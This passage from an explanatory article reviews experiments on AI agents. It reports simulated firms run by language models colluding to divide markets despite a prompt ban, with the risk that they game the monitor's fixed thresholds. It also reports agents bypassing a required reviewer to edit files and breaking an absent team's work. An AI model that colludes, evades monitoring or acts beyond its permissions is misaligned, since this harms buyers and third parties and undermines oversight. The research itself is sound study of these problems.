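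| | No rule | Ban in the prompt | Monitoring and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The ban had no reliable effect, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. We would expect this if the firms gained by colluding and the ban didn't change their payoffs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues designed their penalties to meet a form of the sanction condition.

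Monitoring and fines clearly worked better, but they did not deter every firm. The system issued 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs.

It is also hard to tell how much buyers gained. The researchers measured collusion mainly by market concentration and specialization, and the monitoring program checked for the same signs, so firms could have learned to avoid them while keeping prices high. Firms' profits fell by only 16 per cent, and the fines may account for some of that. The researchers acknowledge that firms might game fixed thresholds, and they tested only markets with two firms. Comparing the prices buyers paid would give a clearer answer.

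A written rule can work when agents have nothing to gain by breaking it. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave pairs of agents separate programming tasks in shared software. Each agent could edit its own files but was supposed to go through a reviewer to change files it did not own. When the reviewer was unavailable, agents often edited their own files as a favour to the other agent. On some tasks, the obvious change would break the work of another team, which was absent and could not object. About 44 per cent of the favours on these tasks broke that team's work, although a safe alternative always existed.

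The agents received no reward for helping. In tests with one model, an instruction to edit only what their own task required stopped the favours completely, but it also ruled out harmless help. When Choudhury and colleagues told agents which of their changes had broken the other team's software, the share of harmful favours fell by about half, and favours became slightly more common. Telling two firms that dividing a market harms their buyers would probably do little to stop them, because they profit from the arrangement.
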